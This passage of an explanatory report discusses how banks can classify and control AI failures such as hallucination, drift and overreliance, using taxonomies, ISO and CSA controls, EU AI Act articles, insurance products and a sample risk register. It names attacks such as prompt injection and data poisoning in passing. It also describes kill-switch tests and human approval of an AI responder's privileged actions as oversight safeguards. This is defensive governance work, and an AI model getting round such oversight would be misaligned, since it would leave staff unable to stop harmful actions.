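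Within each risk area, the assessor sets objectives and looks for measures in the data, the AI component, its embedding in the surrounding software, and its operation. This makes it easier to assign the work from an entry to a particular team. The check that compares a loan summary with the application form belongs to the embedding, and monthly monitoring of the fraud filter belongs to operation.

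The catalogue's disadvantage is that one event can belong under several dimensions. If the bank suspects that criminals caused the drift, its assessor should examine the filter under safety and security as well as reliability. A bank that counts incidents by dimension will then count this one twice. The German original also dates from July 2021, before ChatGPT, so a bank will need to adapt the criteria to a system that writes text.

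### New domains and new properties

Huwyler gives two of the three failures, hallucination and drift, their own domains, "Unreliable Outputs" and "Drift". "Unreliable Outputs" covers false or illogical output "without external manipulation", so it excludes errors caused by the rival's hidden instruction. Its five sub-threats include factual hallucination, source fabrication, logical inconsistency and incorrect summarisation, so a bank can record a factual error separately from an output that misstates a supplied document.

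Huwyler's catalogue has no domain or sub-threat for overreliance. "Misuse" does not fit either, because Huwyler defines it as using AI for unintended, unethical or malicious purposes, and the loan officer is doing none of these.

Separate domains also help with estimating costs. Huwyler recommends different probability models for threats that happen as distinct events and those that develop continuously. Suppose drift makes a fraud filter block 50 extra honest payments in the first month, and the monthly number rises by 50 each month after that. The total reaches 1,050 after six months, but only 300 if the bank notices and corrects the problem after three. Halving the detection time prevents 71% of the wrongly blocked payments. A model that treats drift as a single event with a fixed cost would not capture this benefit.

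The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* lists hallucination as a subtechnique, AISubtech-15.1.19, under the objective "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content". The framework has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Cisco defines the objectives as attackers' goals and the techniques as their methods. Under these definitions, an ordinary hallucination counts as a detailed variant of an attack, which is odd because no attacker is involved.

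Cisco acknowledges elsewhere in the report that harmful content doesn't always result from an attack. A person who reads that passage can see that the code doesn't always mean an attack, but a program that reads only the codes and their parent categories could report every invented bankruptcy as one. The bank should therefore add "no attacker" to the link.

Cisco's taxonomy has no entry for drift or overreliance. Its "Feedback Loop Manipulation" objective resembles the feedback loops that cause some drift, but the only technique listed under it is training data poisoning, so it can match only drift that an attacker causes.

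*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) proposes adding Trust and Autonomy to the CIA triad. Trust means justified confidence in an AI system's claims, and Autonomy means that people keep their independent judgement when they work with it. An invented bankruptcy seems to violate Trust, and an officer who signs without checking seems to have given up Autonomy.

Autonomy fits better than Trust because its definition involves no attacker. Aydin limits Trust to "adversarial manipulation", so it excludes ordinary hallucinations, although he discusses fabricated citations at length. Neither property covers a fraud filter that becomes outdated. In the paper, "drift" refers to a change in a model's stance during one conversation.

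The proposal also includes a risk score, which shows how hard it is to adapt a measure designed for attacks. Aydin multiplies the success rate of an attack by its impact and by a factor for differences between models. He then rescales the results so that the lowest of seven vulnerabilities gets 0 and the highest gets 10. For hallucination, the success rate is the share of invalid identifiers among those that models gave for academic papers when under attack. The median was 93%. With an impact of 1 and a factor of 1.019, the raw result is 0.949, and the rescaled score is

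10 × (0.949 − 0.234) / (0.999 − 0.234) ≈ 9.3

where 0.234 and 0.999 are the lowest and highest raw results.

The experiments included a baseline without an attack, but the score doesn't use it. A model that invents references only when attacked could therefore score as high as one that invents them all the time. Aydin also sets the impact to 1 for every vulnerability, so the score doesn't reflect that an invented bankruptcy matters more than an invented footnote.

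Another problem is that rescaling makes a vulnerability's score depend on other rows. The lowest raw result belongs to a vulnerability in which a model adopts an inappropriate role. If an analyst removed that row, the new lowest result would be 0.633, and the score for hallucination would fall to about 8.6. Under Aydin's example thresholds, a score above 9 means more safeguards are needed before deployment, while 8.6 allows a restricted deployment with human oversight. He offers the thresholds only as an illustration, but a bank that adopted them could change its decision by editing an unrelated row.

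### What incident tests can show

Huwyler's taxonomy is the only one of these that comes with a test on public incidents. All 133 incidents fitted into the nine domains, which Huwyler presents as complete coverage. Misuse, Unreliable Outputs and Supply Chain accounted for 124 of them (93%), and the other six domains, including Drift, shared the remaining nine incidents. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the Drift domain works.

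Complete coverage is also easy to achieve, since a taxonomy with two categories, "attack" and "everything else", would cover every incident. A bank needs a taxonomy in which different people choose the same category for the same incident and that category leads them to a suitable safeguard.

Suppose a supplier updates the model behind a bank's chatbot without telling the bank, and the chatbot starts giving customers the wrong fee. One analyst might choose Unreliable Outputs because the answers are false, another might choose Drift because they changed over time, and a third might choose Supply Chain because the supplier made the change. Coverage is 100% because all three found a category, but no two agree, and they may send the incident to three different teams. Huwyler reports no measure of agreement between classifiers.

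The breadth of the Misuse domain also limits its usefulness. It includes prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation and employees' unauthorised use of AI. A bank that learns that 61% of incidents were misuse can't tell from that figure whether to protect its own chatbot or prepare for criminals who use someone else's software to impersonate its managers.

Huwyler also makes two conflicting statements about which categories were most common. When describing the method, Huwyler names Unreliable Outputs and Biases, based on incidents from 2019 to 2025. In the results, Huwyler names Misuse and Unreliable Outputs, based on incidents from May to November 2025, and reports only a low count for Biases. The statements may refer to different samples, but both describe a review of 133 incidents. The results are safer to cite because they include counts.

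In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) compared 52 case studies from MITRE ATLAS with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and found "substantial but uneven alignment". ATLAS had few cases for some OWASP categories, and OWASP didn't capture the steps that attackers take to prepare. A third kind of gap involved vulnerabilities specific to one type of data, such as images or text.

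This comparison is useful to a security team that wants to combine the two frameworks, but it can't show how much failures without an attacker matter. The case studies document attacks, so a loan refused over an ordinary hallucination would not be among them. A category may have few ATLAS cases because attackers seldom exploit it, even if the failure itself is common.

Huwyler's public incidents include accidents but hardly any drift. Drift is more likely to appear in a bank's own records of complaints, corrected decisions and model reviews.

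A bank could therefore test a catalogue on 30 of its own incidents before adopting it. Several risk officers would independently classify each incident and name the safeguard they would try first. The bank could then measure how often the officers agreed and ask the teams that handled the incidents whether those safeguards would have helped. A random sample might contain no cases of drift or overreliance, so the bank should search for some of each to include.

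## Where controls, laws and insurance place these failures

Risk officers who disagree about an incident's category may still choose the same safeguard. The three analysts who filed the chatbot's wrong fee under different categories could all propose testing its answers against the bank's fee list after every update, because that test can catch a wrong fee whether it came from a guess, an update or an attack.

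For this reason, failures without an attacker usually match lists of safeguards better than lists of threats.

### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

OWASP's AI Exchange, a guide to threats and safeguards for all kinds of AI, sorts safeguards into five groups. One group limits the damage when a model behaves in unwanted ways "by mistake or by manipulation", and includes human oversight, minimal permissions for the model, and continuous testing. OWASP also warns that hallucinations and prompt injections can both change the commands an AI agent issues, so it advises against giving a language model direct control over access rights. A bank that follows this advice is protected in both cases, even if it never learns which one occurred.

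Some useful safeguards are records. With an inventory of deployed AI systems, the bank can find where else it uses a model that has started to invent things. The bank can also learn about a model's weak areas before installing it by reading the model card, the developer's summary of the model's purpose, limits and test results. Neither record stops a model from inventing a bankruptcy, but both make the cause easier to find.

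ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, has a suitable control for each failure. Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) can cover hallucination tests, operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) fits drift, and processes for responsible use (A.9.2) is the nearest match for overreliance. The bank must make these links itself because the standard requires a risk assessment but, as Huwyler notes, leaves the method to each organisation. Huwyler links drift to a "Control 6.4.1", which doesn't match the standard's entry on monitoring, so a cataloguer should check the number before copying it.

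The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix groups safeguards into domains, and only some of them address drift, so a reference to the matrix as a whole is too vague to be useful. Change control fits a supplier's silent update, and logging and monitoring fits drift in general. Encryption, another domain, does nothing against drift. It stops outsiders from reading payment records or altering them unnoticed on their way to the fraud filter, but when honest customers start shopping online, the filter misjudges their payments even though the records arrive encrypted and intact.

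*Illustration: which safeguards help with which failure*

| Safeguard | Hallucination | Overreliance | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | No | No | No |
| Access rights | Limit what a mistaken agent can do | No | Stop unauthorised changes only |
| Comparing output with a source | Yes, if a reliable source exists | Indirectly, because fewer errors reach people | Only if the source is up to date |
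| Regular tests with known answers | Measure it | No | Detect it, if the answers are up to date |
| Version records | No | No | Show changes to the system, but not to the world |
| Human review | Yes, if reviewers really check | No | Sometimes |

Overreliance is a failure of human review, so the register should not list review as the safeguard against it. The entry should list whatever makes officers check properly, such as more time per file. Review is also only a partial safeguard against hallucination. Suppose 1% of loan summaries are false and officers accept 60% of the false ones. Review then reduces the share of files with an uncorrected error from 1% to 0.6%, and a register that lists review as a complete safeguard leaves out that 0.6%.

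### A security product with a drifting model

One company encountered the gap between threat lists and safeguard lists while preparing for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to document a cybersecurity risk assessment. The Act's reporting duties have applied since September 2026, and its main security requirements take effect in December 2027.

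*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how SEUXDR, a security monitoring product from the Cypriot company Clone Systems, was prepared for the Act. A SIEM collects security logs and raises alerts. In SEUXDR, a language model reads the alerts and chooses a response, and programs on the customer's computers carry it out.

The team divided the product into four parts and applied STRIDE to the dashboard and the central manager, the OWASP Top 10 to the web interfaces, and MITRE ATT&CK to the programs on customers' computers. According to the paper, none of these three established methods covered the threats specific to the language model, which were unsafe automated actions, drift, escalation of privileged actions and manipulated prompts. The team took these four threats from the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue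 of safeguards with a family of entries for AI and autonomous technologies.

The gap is partly due to the team's choice of lists. They used OWASP's Top 10 for web applications rather than its Top 10 for LLM applications, and ATT&CK rather than ATLAS. The AI lists include manipulated prompts, and OWASP's Excessive Agency entry covers much of what the team called unsafe automated actions. But the AI lists cover drift only when it results from an attack.

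Koutidis and colleagues trace one of the AI risks, unexpected behaviour by the AI component, through to its safeguards and evidence. They rate this risk as critical. The safeguards include human approval for privileged actions and tracked changes to the response instructions. The evidence consists of the model's decision logs, records of human approvals, a test of the kill switch and a plan for reversing actions. This evidence could convince an auditor that staff can stop a harmful action. Only the decision logs could reveal drift, and only if somebody regularly compared the model's choices with the correct ones.

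The case also shows that counting risks can understate the work needed to address them. AI and autonomous operations accounted for only 4 of the product's 30 risks but needed 14 safeguards, as many as any other area. These numbers come from one product, whose manufacturer employs several of the researchers, and no outside auditor had approved the mapping.

### How the EU AI Act divides the matter

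The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, who use them. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. A credit scorecard can therefore be high-risk, and a loan summariser may be too. The fraud filter probably isn't, because the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from that category.

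The European Commission's *Article 14* deals with overreliance. It requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets its human overseers stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Awareness is a weak requirement because a provider might try to meet it with a warning, probably the weakest remedy for overreliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard the awareness duty is to enforce. It also finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The summariser's provider, for example, can't decide how many files each loan officer has to review.

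Article 14 is much stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can check whether two people confirmed a match far more easily than whether one person was aware of a bias. Still, two reviewers who trust the same system may make the same mistake.

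**Article 15** covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, ordinary failures and attacks appear in separate paragraphs:

- Paragraphs 1 and 3 require an appropriate level of accuracy, consistent performance throughout the system's life, and a statement of its accuracy in the instructions for use.
- Paragraph 4 requires resilience to errors and faults, including those that arise when people use the system. Systems that continue to learn must also limit feedback loops.
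- Paragraph 5 requires resilience to outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities, for example by poisoning training data.

If a scorecard becomes inaccurate because interest rates rise, the duty of consistent performance in Article 15(1) applies. If criminals poison its training data, Article 15(5) applies as well. A catalogue should cite the paragraph number, because "Article 15" alone does not distinguish these cases.

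The article doesn't specify an appropriate level of accuracy. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but for now a bank has to justify its own threshold. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects.

**Article 72** requires a control that closely matches drift. As reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72* (2024), it requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers may supply some of the data. When a bank buys its scorecard, the provider has to monitor performance but the bank has the repayment records, so their contract should state which records the bank will share and how often.

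The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amending law postponed it:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services
- **2 August 2028** for systems built into products that already fall under EU product safety law (Annex I)

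The dates apply to both providers and deployers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the change. Providers collect data under Article 72 to check that a system still meets the high-risk requirements, so the article will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

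An ordinary customer-service chatbot is usually not high-risk, so these three articles won't apply to it even then. But a more general duty already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, which gives a bank a reason to include overreliance in its training.

### What insurers cover

An insurer needs to know which kinds of loss it has agreed to cover, and that may not depend on whether there was an attacker. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found eight products that expressly covered hallucination, seven that covered drift, and eight that covered data poisoning, which is an attack.

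These counts show what insurers claim to cover in public material, mostly marketing and press reports. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, and they describe the results as an upper bound. The contract itself may exclude a particular case or set a low limit.

Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, is an example of how insurance can cover drift. The company that sells an AI system guarantees its performance to customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Suppose a supplier guarantees a bank that its fraud filter will catch at least 90% of fraud, and the share falls to 84%. The supplier compensates the bank and claims the money from Munich Re. If payment under the contract depends only on measured performance, a match by consequence is enough, and nobody has to establish whether new shopping habits or poisoned data caused the decline. The bank still needs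 to know the cause before it retrains the filter.

Older policies can be harder to interpret because many neither mention nor exclude AI. Leung and colleagues call this "silent-AI exposure". If a lawyer files a brief with invented citations, for example, the firm's professional liability insurer might treat it as ordinary negligence or dispute the claim. Some insurers are excluding AI to remove the doubt. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A broader exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley applies to 39 of the 55 threats.

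The study also rates threats against six conditions for insurability. Losses should be random, possible to estimate, independent of each other and limited in size, the premium should be affordable, and the policyholder should not cause the loss on purpose. The study rates hallucination and drift as meeting all six. Insurers have no difficulty with the lack of intent, which leaves fields blank in an attack taxonomy.

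The rating for independence seems too generous when drift comes from a shared model. Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks, each with a 2% chance of a claim each year. The insurer expects an average of two claims a year, whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more in one year is below 1 in 20,000. If all the banks use the same hosted model and a bad update is the only cause of claims, there is a 2% chance that all 100 will claim at once. Leung and colleagues treat this as a separate threat, called foundation model concentration, and found no public product that covers such losses across many policyholders.

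Insurance cover for drift is also more common than public evidence of losses from it. A companion study of 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026 recorded none for drift. Companies may not report drift, as Huwyler suggests, or it may seldom cause losses large enough to attract attention. Claims data could help settle the question, but Munich Re does not publish loss figures for aiSure.

Overreliance is not among the 55 threats, although the study mentions that a person's decision to rely on an AI system can lead to a loss. The nearest entry is Trust Exploitation, which comes from OWASP's list for AI agents and, judging by its title, concerns an attack. A bank whose officers sign false summaries may therefore have to claim on its professional liability policy, and should ask the insurer how it would treat such a claim.

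Insurance leaves the number of false summaries unchanged, so the register should record it separately from the safeguards.

### A register for a customer-service assistant

Suppose a bank's assistant uses a hosted model. The assistant answers customers' simple questions by searching the bank's manual, and drafts replies to complaints for employees to check. The bank could record the failures as follows.

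*Illustration: causes and references*

| Failure | Cause | Kind of match | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model guesses when the manual has no answer | By cause; by control | OWASP LLM07:2026, Misinformation; ATLAS safeguard AML.M0020. ATLAS technique: none, because nobody attacked |
| Factual inconsistency | Two pages of the manual conflict, and the search may find either | By consequence | OWASP LLM07:2026, Misinformation. ATLAS technique: none, because nobody planted the conflicting page |
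| Overreliance | Employees have too little time to check drafts | By cause, but the reference is broader | NIST AI 600-1, Human-AI Configuration. ATLAS technique: none, because the employee is authorised and means no harm |
| Drift | The supplier changes the model, or the bank changes a fee but not the manual | By control | ATLAS safeguard AML.M0008; ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.6. ATLAS technique: none without evidence of an attacker |

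*Illustration: indicators, thresholds, safeguards and owners*

| Failure | Indicator | Alert threshold | Safeguard | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Answers with an unsupported statement in a monthly sample of 1,000 | 16 or more | Block statements that no passage in the manual supports | The assistant's product manager |
| Factual inconsistency | Conflicting answers to 100 questions, each asked in three wordings every week | Any conflict about a fee or deadline | Keep one approved page for each fee and deadline | The manual's editor |
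| Overreliance | Planted wrong drafts that employees approve, and correct drafts that they reject | Over 20% approved or over 10% rejected | Show the source beside each statement and allow more time per draft | The head of customer service |
| Drift | Weekly score on 200 questions with known answers, and the population stability index for question topics | 5 percentage points below the launch score, or an index above 0.1 | Retest after every change and pass affected topics to employees | The assistant's product manager |

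The thresholds depend on what the bank can tolerate. Here it accepts unsupported statements in 1% of answers, so it expects about ten such answers in a sample of 1,000. With an alert at 16, it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month and about an 85% chance of noticing if the rate doubles. If it checked only 100 answers and set the alert at three, it would have about an 8% chance of a false alarm and would notice a doubling only about a third of the time. But at three minutes per answer, checking the larger sample takes 50 hours a month.

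The overreliance row covers employees but not customers. A customer who asks the bank about its own fees can't reasonably be expected to check the answer elsewhere, so a wrong answer belongs in another row.

The expected answers for the drift test should come from the official fee list. If somebody copied them from the manual, the assistant would pass the test while quoting an outdated fee.

Suppose an auditor insists that the drift row needs an ATLAS technique, and the cataloguer enters AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning. The bank's ticket system sends every alert with an ATLAS technique to security operations. In March the bank raises a card fee, but nobody updates the manual, and the weekly test triggers an alert.

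A security analyst checks who had access to the training data, finds no intrusion and closes the ticket. That is reasonable for a suspected poisoning, but the assistant still quotes the old fee. If 50 customers a day ask about it, 1,500 will get the wrong answer in 30 days. More analysts wouldn't help, because security operations can't change the manual or decide which questions the assistant answers.

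With the original row, the alert goes to the product manager, who can pass questions about the fee to employees and ask the editor to correct the page. If that takes two days, about 100 customers get the wrong answer.

Security operations may still be the best team to receive the alert, because it often has staff on duty around the clock. It can forward the alert to the product manager, who remains responsible for the risk. If the version records show an unapproved change, the product manager should ask security operations to investigate.
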